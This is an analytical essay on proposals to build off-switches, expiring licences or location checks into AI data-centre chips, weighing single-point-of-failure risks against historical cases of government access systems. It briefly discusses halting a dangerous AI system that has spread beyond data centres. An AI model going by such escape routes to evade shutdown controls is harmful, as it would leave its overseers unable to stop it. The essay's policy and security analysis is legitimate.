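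An off-switch would not help officials find the right chips, which is another obstacle Colgan and colleagues describe. If officials did know which data centre to stop, they might not need anything in the chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively easy, technically, to shut down an AI system confined to data centres. A system that has spread to personal computers is harder to stop, and controls on data-centre chips would not reach those computers. Expiring licences also take effect only when the current licence runs out. Emergencies are therefore a weaker argument for off-switches in chips than smuggling is, though they get more public attention.

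Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are mainly interested in a third use, enforcing an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. Governments that signed one might want chips to stop working unless several of them approved the work. Licensing could do this, and so could Petrie and Aarne's broader proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. But Barnett and colleagues rate such hardware-based controls at low readiness, meaning there is no working prototype. They give a high rating to monitoring and restrictions applied to a whole data centre, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely on those. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many countries would refuse to give anyone that much power over their computers.

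### Representative Foster's licensing plan

In 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who had designed computer chips, planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. For the second measure, the original Chip Security Act included only a study. Foster now plans to return to the issue in 2027 with a licensing proposal that Infobae describes as stricter than the Act.

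The fullest account of Foster's thinking is a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025). It describes a chip that checks its licence against a trusted clock every time it starts and won't run if the licence has expired. Owners might renew every six months. The 2027 bill could differ from this design.

A six-month renewal period would be convenient for honest owners but slow for enforcement. Someone who diverted a chip just after a renewal could use it for half a year. If the chip checked only at start-up, it could run even longer, until somebody restarted it. Petrie's designs avoid this loophole by counting work as the chip does it, and Foster's could avoid it by repeating the check every day.

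Foster wants to do much more than prevent smuggling. Owners of many chips would have to report how they used them, and a government could raise any failure to report when the licence came up for renewal. Foster gave Elon Musk as an example of someone who might stop reporting, which suggests that licensing would apply to American companies as well as foreign ones. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, does not apply to chips inside the United States.

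Foster also doesn't want the American president to control the licences alone. In the talk, Foster proposed dividing the signing key among about six democracies essential to the chip supply chain, so that any four of them could issue a licence. No single government could then approve or block renewals, but any three could block them by refusing to sign. Foster hopes that, in the long term, these countries would have to agree on licence conditions, which would give international AI safety meetings something definite to decide.

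## The argument that mandated control creates a single point of failure

A single point of failure is one component, key or office whose loss or capture affects every system that depends on it. The best-known claim that mandated chip controls would create one comes from Nvidia's August 2025 "No Backdoors" post, written by its chief security officer, David Reber. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* explains that Reber was answering the Chinese government's accusation that Nvidia had hidden a backdoor in the H20, a chip made for Chinese data centres. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law made much the same argument against the Chip Security Act.

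They argue that if a law puts the same control into every chip, the expected harm from that control will exceed its benefit. Somebody has to hold the keys to it, and sooner or later an attacker will get those keys or find a flaw in the control's code. If the flaw is in the silicon, nobody can patch it, and the chips run hospitals, traffic systems and other critical services.

Reber contrasts such controls with "defense in depth", the practice of layering safeguards so that no single flaw can bring down a system. The principle is sound, but how badly a control violates it depends on the control's design. Several of the argument's premises hold for an "off" command but not for a location check.

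### Which chips would have the control

No current bill covers every chip. The June 2026 U.S. House text of the Chip Security Act, for example, exempts domestic chips. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that makers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so someone who found a flaw in an exported chip could also use it against American government, military and business systems.

This reply is strong for controls built into the silicon. Nvidia would be unlikely to design a separate American version because of the expense, so domestic chips would contain the control circuits even if no law required them there. The reply is much weaker for software controls, because an American owner could choose not to install them.

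The premise about hospitals has a similar problem, because the Act covers only data-centre chips. But a hospital without them may still depend on an AI model running in a data centre elsewhere, and CyberScoop names banking, power grids and water systems among the services starting to use AI agents. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sees a risk to life only where the surrounding systems lack a proper shutdown procedure or backup.

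Operators, however, mostly plan for one machine or one building to fail. Their backup site is no help if its chips have the same control and stop at the same moment. This is the most serious part of the argument, and it would apply even if the control were very reliable, because a rare failure that hits everything at once can do more damage than many small ones.

### What a stolen or destroyed key would do

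Nvidia and the Center are more confident than they can justify that attackers will get in. An authority could keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without revealing the key. Nvidia's customers already rely on the company to keep a firmware key safe. However, the control would have to stay secure for as long as the chips were in use, and a key with a 2 percent chance of being stolen each year has an 18 percent chance of being stolen within ten years. Attackers may not need the key if the design has a flaw, as the Clipper chip's did.

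The consequences of a compromise depend greatly on how the control is designed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers who exploited a licensing system could make all American chips useless, but a stolen key would have that effect only in a different design.

| What goes wrong | "Off" command | Expiring licence | Read-only location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief gets the authority's key or server | The thief can stop every chip the command reaches | The thief can keep any chip running | The thief can read location records or falsify results |
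| Someone destroys every copy of the key or data | Nobody can stop a chip, and all keep running | All chips stop as their licences run out | Enforcers lose information, and all chips keep running |
| The connection fails | Chips keep running | Chips stop when their licences run out, unless new ones arrive another way | Chips keep running but do not report |
| The authority abuses its power | It can stop chosen chips at once | It can stop chosen chips at the next renewal | It can misuse what it learns |

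A thief who could issue an "off" command would have the same power as the authority to shut down chips. The damage would depend partly on how many data centres let the command through and whether stopped chips could be restarted. Letting owners restart chips by hand could reduce a disaster to a disruption of a few hours, but smugglers could then restart their chips too.

An expiring licence is safer if the signing key is stolen. In Petrie's embedded design, a valid licence can only add to a chip's allowance, so the thief could give chips more time but could not take any away. Export enforcement would collapse, but the thief could not use the key to shut down the hospitals' chips.

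The danger with licences is losing the ability to issue them. Petrie lists deliberate destruction of the keys used to issue licences as a separate attack, which would permanently disable the chips. The standard defence is to keep encrypted backups in several places, but each backup gives attackers another copy to steal. An attacker who stole one copy and destroyed the rest could presumably demand a high price for it.

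Fixing this by letting chips run freely if the authority disappears would let smugglers evade the controls. A chip can't distinguish an authority that has lost its keys from an owner who has unplugged the network cable, so a smuggler would only have to isolate the chip and wait.

A read-only check avoids this problem because no chip needs the result to work. Jacobs goes further in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writing that Nvidia has no technical means of deactivating a chip. That is true of the monitoring software, but it doesn't hold for Nvidia itself, which also signs the chips' firmware and could use it to deactivate them.

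The Center for Cybersecurity Policy replies that even a location mechanism could give attackers a way to disable the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that the check would run separately from the chip's main work, much as temperature monitoring does. Either could be right, depending on how well the designers isolate the code, but a location check is far less risky than a key designed to stop chips.

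### Splitting a key among five holders

Petrie's main answer to theft is quorum control, which splits the key among independent holders so that none of them has all of it. A set number of holders must approve a licence or command before it can be signed. Their shares then combine to produce a single signature that the chip can check as usual.

Suppose each of five holders has a 5 percent chance of an attacker compromising its share in a given year. If any one share is enough to sign, the attacker fails only when all five holders stay safe. The chance of that is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77.4 percent, so the chance of capture is 22.6 percent.

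If three shares are necessary, the attacker needs three, four or five successes:

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.00116

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four holders out of five. The result is about 0.12 percent, nearly 200 times lower than with one share.

Holders can also be unavailable, because of a fire, a strike or a refusal to sign. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of that as well. The same arithmetic then gives the chance that too few holders remain:

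| Shares needed | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

How many of the five holders should have to sign depends on what the signature does. For an "off" command, requiring all five is attractive. If a holder is missing, the authority can't stop any chips that day, which is a nuisance for enforcement but harmless to everyone else. For an expiring licence, requiring all five would be reckless, since one missing holder, or a hostile one who refused to sign, could eventually stop every chip. Requiring two or three makes more sense there, because forged licences do less damage than a shortage of real ones.

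Under the same assumptions, Representative Foster's plan, in which any four of six democracies could issue a licence, would rarely fail. An attacker would capture the four or more shares needed to issue licences about 0.009 percent of the time. Three or more holders would be unavailable, leaving too few to issue a licence, about 0.2 percent of the time.

All these figures depend on the assumption that the holders fail independently, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Five offices may well buy the same model of security module, run the same signing software and hire the same contractor. An attacker who breaks the signature algorithm needs none of their shares. Five agencies of one government may also all obey the same order.

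A 1 percent chance of an event that compromises all five holders together would raise the risk of capture from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent when three of the five signatures are required. When all five are required, the risk would rise from roughly one in three million to one in a hundred. Requiring five signatures instead of three would then add almost no protection. Money would be better spent on making the holders different from each other, with separate equipment, staff and legal systems.

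An attacker can also collect shares over time, stealing one this year and another in three years. If nobody notices and the shares stay valid for five years, each holder's chance of compromise grows to 22.6 percent, and the chance that an attacker captures the three of five shares needed grows to 8 percent. Holders can prevent this by replacing their shares regularly, without changing the key or touching the chips. Replacing them every year lowers the five-year risk of capture to about 0.6 percent.

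Even a perfect quorum protects only the key. An attacker who tampered with the list of approved chips could get honest holders to sign something harmful, so each holder would have to check requests for itself. Checking is slow, and it couldn't be done by hand in a system that signs thousands of licences a second.

### Separate keys and longer licences

Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. Suppose a million chips share one key that has a 5 percent chance of being stolen. If each batch of 50,000 has its own key instead, and each of the 20 keys has an independent 5 percent chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft rises to 64 percent, but each theft exposes only 50,000 chips. The expected loss is 50,000 chips either way, but with separate keys, losing all million at once is very unlikely.

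Giving each batch of chips its own key works only if the keys are stored in different places, because 20 keys in one vault are little better than one key. The authority also has to back up all 20 keys, and if it permanently lost one, the chips in that batch would stop working for good.

In Petrie's main design, the public number used to check licences is fixed in the chip's wiring, so giving each batch a new number also adds the manufacturing cost of altering at least one photomask. The factory could instead write the number into fuses after manufacture, which would be more flexible, but Petrie warns that this makes accidental or deliberate errors easier.

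Longer licences make outages less disruptive. If renewals are spread evenly and owners always wait until the last moment, a one-day failure of the licensing service would stop about one in seven chips on weekly licences, but only about one in thirty on 30-day licences. If owners instead renewed halfway through the period, no chip on a 30-day licence would stop unless the service was down for more than 15 days. For emergencies, Petrie proposes sending licences by satellite or carrying them in on storage devices.

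A longer licence slows enforcement, and it does not protect against a power cut. Chips with the embedded design lose their allowance when the power goes off, so a data centre that lost both its electricity and its connection in a storm could not restart them until new licences arrived, however much time the old ones had left. Hospitals and emergency services would probably need those chips most at such a time.

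### Flaws that nobody can patch

NVIDIA calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control", but its own example suggests that hardware flaws are not always permanent. NVIDIA's post praises the industry's quick response to Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities in the hardware design of computer processors. Chip makers dealt with them largely through software and firmware updates that worked around the hardware, sometimes slowing the processors. They could likewise update a licence check that runs in firmware.

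A control designed to stop a chip's owner from tampering with it has to block most changes. A designer could allow changes that carry an approved signature, but then whoever holds the approval key controls every chip, and the key becomes the single point of failure. Updates also eventually stop. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that older chips could keep a flaw after the rules had changed, and that security teams already struggle with products near the end of their lives.

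Cryptography is the part most likely to need changing. Signature schemes rely on hard mathematical problems, and during 2026 AI systems made several of those problems look less safe. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. Human experts had studied HAWK for more than two years. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*.

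HAWK was a candidate for an American standard until 29 July, one day after Anthropic's announcement, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). No working system depended on it, so the standards process served its purpose. But a chipmaker that had already built HAWK into its hardware would have had to choose between redoing years of work and selling chips with weak protection.

In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found two weaknesses in RSA, a much older scheme, when it uses 1024-bit keys. The Russian-language article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) describes both:

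- The agents found a way to forge signatures when the attacker controls about half or more of the data block that the key signs. It improves on the best earlier attack on keys of this length by a factor of 1,600, and took less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key itself.
- They also found a cheaper way to factor many keys of the same length together. The average cost of each additional 1024-bit key fell by a factor of 30.

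Nobody should choose 1024-bit RSA for a new chip, and the attacks do not threaten keys of 2048 bits or more. But they do show the risk of old choices that people can't revise. They also weaken the case for giving each batch of chips its own key. Separate keys protect well against theft but less well against mathematical attacks, because much of the work of breaking one key helps to break others of the same kind.

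Newer encryption schemes do not easily solve this problem. A rumour in late November that an AI lab had broken 2048-bit RSA was unfounded, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. On 30 November, though, Anthropic said that an algorithm it had developed lowered its long-term confidence in two major post-quantum standards, which are meant to replace RSA. There is no practical threat yet. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, told the newspaper that credible claims concerned lattice-based schemes, a leading family of post-quantum methods, and that these had "no obvious replacement". A designer who today had to permanently build one algorithm into chips that would still be in use in the late 2030s would have no clearly safe choice.

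American agencies are treating the problem as serious but not urgent. In a joint statement on 2 December, they said recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the government is including chip designers and manufacturers in its plans for faster upgrades. The National Security Agency has advised the agencies that run national security systems to upgrade their hardware and software, and to isolate and monitor whatever they cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A chip that needs a new licence every week would be awkward to isolate, because someone would have to bring in each licence by hand.

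The harm from a broken cryptographic algorithm depends on the design of the control. If attackers could forge "off" commands, every chip with that algorithm hardwired would be open to sabotage for the rest of its life, and operators could only try to block the messages. If attackers could forge licences, the chips would keep working but the government would lose control over them, which is mostly a problem of effectiveness rather than safety.

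Petrie's mixture of security blocks is meant for this situation. Some blocks would use quantum-resistant signatures, others would share a 256-bit secret with the authority, and a few would use no cryptographic algorithm. Each of those few would hold 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would have seen up to half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 unknown bits to forge the next licence. There are roughly 34 million possibilities, which would take about a year to try at one guess per second. An attacker who could keep requesting new random choices until an easy one came up would need less time.

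Mixing the blocks makes the chip more dependent on the authority. The shared secrets have to exist outside the chip as well as inside it, so the authority would need a database of them that nobody could steal or erase. If the service for any one kind of block failed, the blocks of that kind would stop and the chip would be useless, even though the other blocks had valid licences.

### The update keys that makers already hold

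Supporters of mandated controls have a good reply to much of this. AI chips already have a single point of failure, the maker's firmware-signing key. If the risk of someone stealing that key is acceptable, it is hard to see why a location check would not be. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that such a check could use the same secure channels Nvidia uses for attestation.

Critics can answer that a mandate adds a new key holder, a new purpose and a public target. If the government gets its own key, an attacker can go after whichever organisation is more careless. A mandate that worked entirely through Nvidia's existing systems would avoid this risk.

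The new purpose matters more, because a maker's key protects owners from tampering, while a licensing key is meant to let an authority overrule them. A licensing key also creates a new dependence, since the chips would stop if the authority lost it. If Nvidia lost every copy of its signing key today, it could not issue updates, but its chips would keep running their current firmware.

Owners also have some protection against a bad update that they would not have against a bad command. A careful operator can try new firmware on a few machines, wait a week and then install it on the rest. An "off" command is useful to the authority only if it works immediately and without the owner's approval, so nobody can test it first.

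CyberScoop's argument that a legal mandate would show attackers where to look is weaker. It is already well known in the field that Nvidia signs its firmware, and hiding a new control would be worse than announcing it. At most, a mandate would assure attackers that the same control will be in millions of chips for years, which would make a long and expensive attack easier to justify.

The supporters' reply works for a location check that relies on the chip's existing attestation, but not for expiring licences. It partly works for an "off" command, since a thief with the maker's key could already do similar damage more slowly.

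### Misuse by the rightful holder

Most of the security debate is about stolen keys, but an authority can also do harm with a key it holds legitimately. In NVIDIA's parking-brake comparison, the car dealer has every right to the remote control and uses it because "they decide you shouldn't be driving". No security module or quorum would prevent that, because the system would be working as its designers intended.

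A June 2026 order suggests how such a failure might happen. The Trump administration told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals everywhere from two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that the company cut off all users because it was difficult to work out which ones the order covered. Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models* reports that Anthropic said the authorities had given no detailed public explanation, and that 76 security experts signed an open letter about the ban.

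The order involved no chip control, and it needed a company, Anthropic, to carry it out. Supporters could fairly say that governments can already shut down AI services and that a kill switch would add little, but Anthropic could have argued, delayed or gone to court. If the government had been able to stop the chips itself, it would not have needed anyone else's agreement, and everything else running on those chips would have stopped too. The order also affected far more people than it named, which seems likely to happen again whenever officials have an imprecise tool and little time.

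Misuse is easier to hide with an expiring licence than with a shutdown order, which people notice and journalists report. If a renewal doesn't arrive, the cause could be a political decision, a lost form or a broken server, and the owner may not find out which until the chip has stopped. An official who wanted a concession from a foreign company, or a chipmaker that wanted a customer to buy newer models, might only need to delay renewals.

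A law could reduce the risk by making renewal automatic unless the authority published a reason for refusing, and by letting the chip keep running during an appeal. This would help honest owners a lot, and although it would also give smugglers some extra weeks, that seems acceptable. Splitting the key among governments, as Foster proposes, would also help, but governments do not make decisions independently. Three allies in a trade dispute with the same country might all refuse to sign its licences on the same day.

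Petrie treats who should authorise chips, and on what grounds, as outside the scope of the design. That is reasonable for an engineering paper, but it means that even a completely successful design would not answer this part of Nvidia's objection.

### Whether the harm exceeds the benefit

Neither NVIDIA nor the Center for Cybersecurity Policy quantifies the harm or the benefit, so their conclusion is a judgement. It depends partly on how long a stoppage would last and how likely it is. As a rough example, if a million chips cost $40,000 each with their servers and last five years, each provides about $150 worth of hardware time a week. A one-week stoppage would therefore waste about $150 million. If the chance of such a stoppage is 1 percent a year, the expected cost is $1.5 million a year, or $1.50 per chip.

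Whether a failure can be undone matters more here than how likely it is. Suppose someone destroys the licensing keys and the chips never work again, a loss of $40 billion. Even if the chance is only one in a thousand each year, the expected cost is $40 million a year, more than 25 times as much as in the previous case.

These figures leave out the people who rely on the chips, and a week without some services could cost far more than the hardware. They also leave out the benefit, which depends on how much a smuggled chip adds to a rival's military power, and nobody has a convincing dollar estimate of that. Nvidia's conclusion is plausible for controls that can stop every chip at once, and supporters of those controls should have to show that a failure would be small and reversible. The conclusion is much harder to defend for read-only checks, because the worst direct result of a failure is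 that thieves learn more about the chips while enforcers know as little as they did before.

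## What happened to earlier systems built for government access

Nvidia predicts that attackers will find their way into any access built for a government. Past systems offer a partial check on this prediction, because governments have been putting such access into telephones, networks and encryption machines for decades. Outsiders took control of some of these systems, others failed for different reasons, and one worked for its owners for almost half a century.

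### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced a chip that would protect phone calls from ordinary eavesdroppers but let police with a warrant decrypt them. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the chip's cipher. Each chip had its own secret key, and two "escrow" agencies would each hold a share of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with both shares of the chip's secret key could recover it. The chip at the other end would not decrypt the call until it received a valid block.

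Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested that refusal in 1994 on a sample card from the NSA. His *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) explains that the receiving chip could not confirm most of what the block contained, so it relied on a 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so by trying about that many random blocks, a user could find one that passed the check but was useless to the police.

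The flaw Blaze found let a chip's own user keep the strong encryption and shut the government out. It gave outsiders no way to listen, and it became public through his research rather than through criminal use. NVIDIA therefore overstates the episode when it describes it as the discovery of flaws that "could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software". Its claim that the key store was a central target is better supported. Blaze agrees that a growing database of keys would have been very attractive to eavesdroppers, although no theft from it ever came to light.

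Clipper failed largely because hardly anyone wanted it. AT&T was the only company to make a full product, a telephone add-on costing more than $1,000, and the government promised to buy many of them as an incentive. Meanwhile, software encryption was becoming almost free. By the end of the 1990s, the government had given up and relaxed the export rules it had used to promote the scheme.

Police seem to have managed without built-in access for some time. Blaze cites the official count for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and still got the evidence in all six cases. Police have complained about encryption much more since about 2014, as phones and messaging apps began to encrypt by default.

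For chip controls, the equivalent of Blaze's discovery would be a way for smugglers to forge licences. This would defeat enforcement but wouldn't stop anyone's chips from working.

### Wiretapping systems that outsiders reached

Modern telephone exchanges contain software that sends the police copies of a suspect's calls. In 2004 somebody used it to spy on the Greek government. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstruct the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

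Vodafone Greece used telephone exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson. A software upgrade in early 2003 added the function for copying calls, although Vodafone had not bought Ericsson's interception product. In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders added about 6,500 lines of code that used this function to send copies of calls to phones they controlled. They tapped the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy.

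Nobody noticed the intrusion for more than five months. Then the intruders updated their code and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving, which made an exchange report errors. Ericsson found the code in March 2005. Vodafone removed it within days, which probably warned the intruders before anybody could trace their phones. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who the intruders were or how many calls they heard. The Greek privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million.

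Vodafone had the wiretapping function but hadn't bought the product for supervising it. That product would have made the spying easier to catch, because it keeps a list of authorised wiretaps that an auditor can compare with the taps actually running. This is good evidence for the worry that a control built for exported chips would also lie dormant in American ones, where an intruder could still use it and the owner would have little reason to watch it. Spinellis notes that Blaze drew a similar lesson, that interception functions are attractive targets. Another security researcher, Steven Bellovin, agreed and stressed the importance of keeping logs. Vodafone had kept the relevant logs for only five days.

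The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires American carriers to support court-ordered wiretaps. A carrier employee is supposed to activate each tap. In 2024 investigators discovered that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had spent months inside the carriers' networks. US officials have said the group targeted nine American companies and stole call audio and many call records, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

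Critics of government access often describe this as a break-in through the wiretap system. The privacy group EPIC (2025), for example, writes that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA had required. In December 2024, however, a senior FBI official said the hackers had accessed the CALEA systems but had not necessarily entered through them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two of the victims, they had explored other parts of the network first.

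Later official statements fit this account. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order from the federal communications regulator, attributes the intrusions to publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an FBI official, Michael Machtinger, also blamed basic vulnerabilities, and said the group had affected more than 80 countries and was still a threat. The wiretap systems were therefore among the hackers' targets once they were inside, but probably not the main reason they were able to get in.

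Without CALEA, the hackers could still have stolen call records, because carriers keep those anyway. But the interception systems also gave them a chance to learn whom the United States was watching.

A June 2022 report for the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the phone networks. CISA withheld the report from the public for four years, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA obliged carriers to secure their whole networks. It rescinded the ruling that November, arguing that the law covers only the part of the network where wiretaps happen and that cooperation with carriers works better. Carriers now have a clearer duty under CALEA to provide access than to protect the systems around it. A chip law could repeat this mistake if it specified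 what data a company must collect but did not require the company to secure that data.

Governments also lose data they collect themselves. In February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity in a system that stores records of whom surveillance targets communicate with. The intruders probably obtained the targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). They got in through an internet provider's vendor, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Press reports describe China as the suspected source, but the FBI has not publicly confirmed this.

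The system held no recordings, but its list of numbers was valuable in itself. It is the best precedent for the chip location records that the Commerce Department could keep under the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act. Those records would likewise hold no AI models.

### Weakened encryption

Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. In the 2000s the NSA promoted a random-number generator called Dual EC, which contained a large fixed number, Q. Microsoft researchers warned in 2007 that whoever chose Q could hold a matching secret that would reveal the generator's output.

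Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, put the Dual EC algorithm into its NetScreen firewalls in 2008 despite suspicions that the NSA had built a backdoor into it for its own use. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that the Pentagon, a major customer, had made including the algorithm a condition of some future contracts. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden support the suspicion of a backdoor. The NSA has declined to discuss it.

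In 2012 hackers got into Juniper's systems and replaced Q with a number of their own. Bloomberg identifies them as APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government. With the secret that matched the new number, they could decrypt the private connections of Juniper's customers. Those customers included banks, telecoms companies and the US military, so the potential harm was great. The firewalls went on working normally, and Juniper did not find the change until December 2015. As of 2021, no victim other than Juniper had come to light, but Juniper had warned customers that they had no way to tell whether anyone had decrypted their traffic.

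Juniper Networks (2020) told Congress that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by Dual EC. That may well be true of the break-in, but it doesn't address what the hackers did next. Because the weakness was already there, they could take it over by changing one number, which is much easier to hide than a new backdoor. However, they returned in 2014 and added a separate backdoor, so they would probably have succeeded without Dual EC, though at a greater risk of discovery.

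This case suggests a danger for expiring licences. An attacker who could replace the public number that a chip's firmware uses to check licences could issue licences the chip would accept, and the real authority's licences would stop working. Petrie's embedded design avoids this by fixing the number in the wiring. A firmware version would have to protect the number at least as carefully as the authority protects its signing key.

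Export rules have left weaknesses behind before. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so companies added deliberately weak modes for foreign customers. After the rules changed in 2000, companies kept these modes so that old and new products could still connect. The modes were still exposing Americans in 2015, when researchers found ways to exploit them. According to lecture slides from UC San Diego, 10 to 25 percent of popular websites were affected. By then, anybody could break a 512-bit key, the old export grade, for $75 of rented computing.

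Crypto AG is the best counterexample to the claim that outsiders always break into systems built for government access. The Swiss company sold encryption machines to governments around the world. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970 and made sure they could read many of its customers' messages. A CIA history obtained by the Washington Post calls the operation "the intelligence coup of the century". The BND left in the early 1990s, the CIA sold the company's assets in 2018, and the full story became public only in 2020.

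No hostile power is known to have captured this access, but a rival that had done so would have kept quiet. The access did spread beyond the two owners. Possibly "five or six" countries read the messages, according to the CIA history quoted by The Daily Beast. The Local (2020) reports that Swiss intelligence knew from 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and that it benefited from the arrangement. The parliament's intelligence oversight committee, GPDel (2020), reports that the Swiss government did not find out until November 2019.

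The customers lost their secrets, and at least one Crypto AG employee was also harmed when Iran jailed him for several months in 1992. DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* reports that the BND allegedly paid $1 million for his release, and that one historian of espionage says the affair helped persuade the agency to leave the operation.

Crypto AG's owners could keep control of their secret access partly because so few people knew it existed. A chip control required by a public law would not have that protection.

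### Machines that somebody stopped from a distance

Those cases all involve eavesdropping. Farm machines, cars and modems are better precedents for remote disablement.

In May 2022 CNN reported, citing one unnamed local businessman, that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They drove some to Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away, and found that they would not start. Somebody had tracked the machines by GPS and locked them remotely. Supporters of disablement want almost exactly this to happen to smuggled chips. But the businessman also said that the thieves were looking for experts to bypass the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

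Car dealers in the United States put similar devices in cars they sell to buyers with poor credit. In 2010 *Wired* reported that a former employee of a dealership in Austin, Texas, had used a colleague's account to disable more than 100 customers' cars and set off their horns. Drivers missed work and paid for tow trucks. The dealership stopped the attack after about five days by resetting its staff's passwords.

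By 2014, about two million American cars had these devices, according to *The New York Times*. The Austin attack was small, affecting about one car for every 20,000 that had the devices by then. Lenders using the devices as intended were a greater danger to drivers. For example, a mother in Las Vegas who was three days behind on a payment could not drive her sick daughter to hospital.

An attack on satellite modems is much more worrying. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the management network of the KA-SAT satellite internet service. Viasat, which owns the service, said the attackers used legitimate management commands to overwrite part of the memory in tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. Viasat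 said the modems were not permanently damaged, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was the quickest way to get customers back online.

The attackers used Viasat's ordinary maintenance functions, not a built-in kill switch. This strengthens the supporters' argument that makers already hold dangerous powers over their products. But the attack also shows that a hostile government with access to an "off" command would save it for the first hour of a war.

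Machines can also stop without an attacker. On 6 December 2018, tens of millions of mobile customers, mainly of O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan, lost service. O2's data network took about a day to recover. Ericsson, which supplied both companies, traced the failure to an expired certificate in its software. The expiry date was known years ahead, and neither Ericsson nor its customers wanted the equipment to stop. Expiring licences for chips would create many more such dates, and the chips' owners might be in dispute with the office that renews the licences.

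### "Keys Under Doormats" and the replies to it

The best-known general argument against government access is "Keys Under Doormats", a 2015 paper by 15 security researchers, including Blaze, Bellovin and Bruce Schneier. It opposed "exceptional access", meaning a guaranteed way for police to read encrypted data. The paper makes four main arguments:

- Exceptional access would undo "forward secrecy", the practice of discarding keys after use so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages.
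- It would add complexity to millions of connected apps and services, and complexity hides security flaws.
- Whoever held the keys would become a concentrated target.
- Nobody knows how to govern such access across countries, or how to stop governments with no respect for human rights from demanding it too.

In 2018, Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed a system that would let police unlock a phone if they physically had it and the manufacturer helped. Unlocking the phone would permanently disable it. Requiring physical possession would make mass surveillance difficult, and disabling the phone would prevent anyone from secretly accessing it and then returning it in working order.

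Schneier argues in *Ray Ozzie's Encryption Backdoor* that designing a backdoor is easy but making sure only the right people use it is hard. He quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who says there is no system for detecting key theft and that hardware security modules are very vulnerable. If Green is right, storing a chip-licensing key in such a module would be less reassuring than it sounds.

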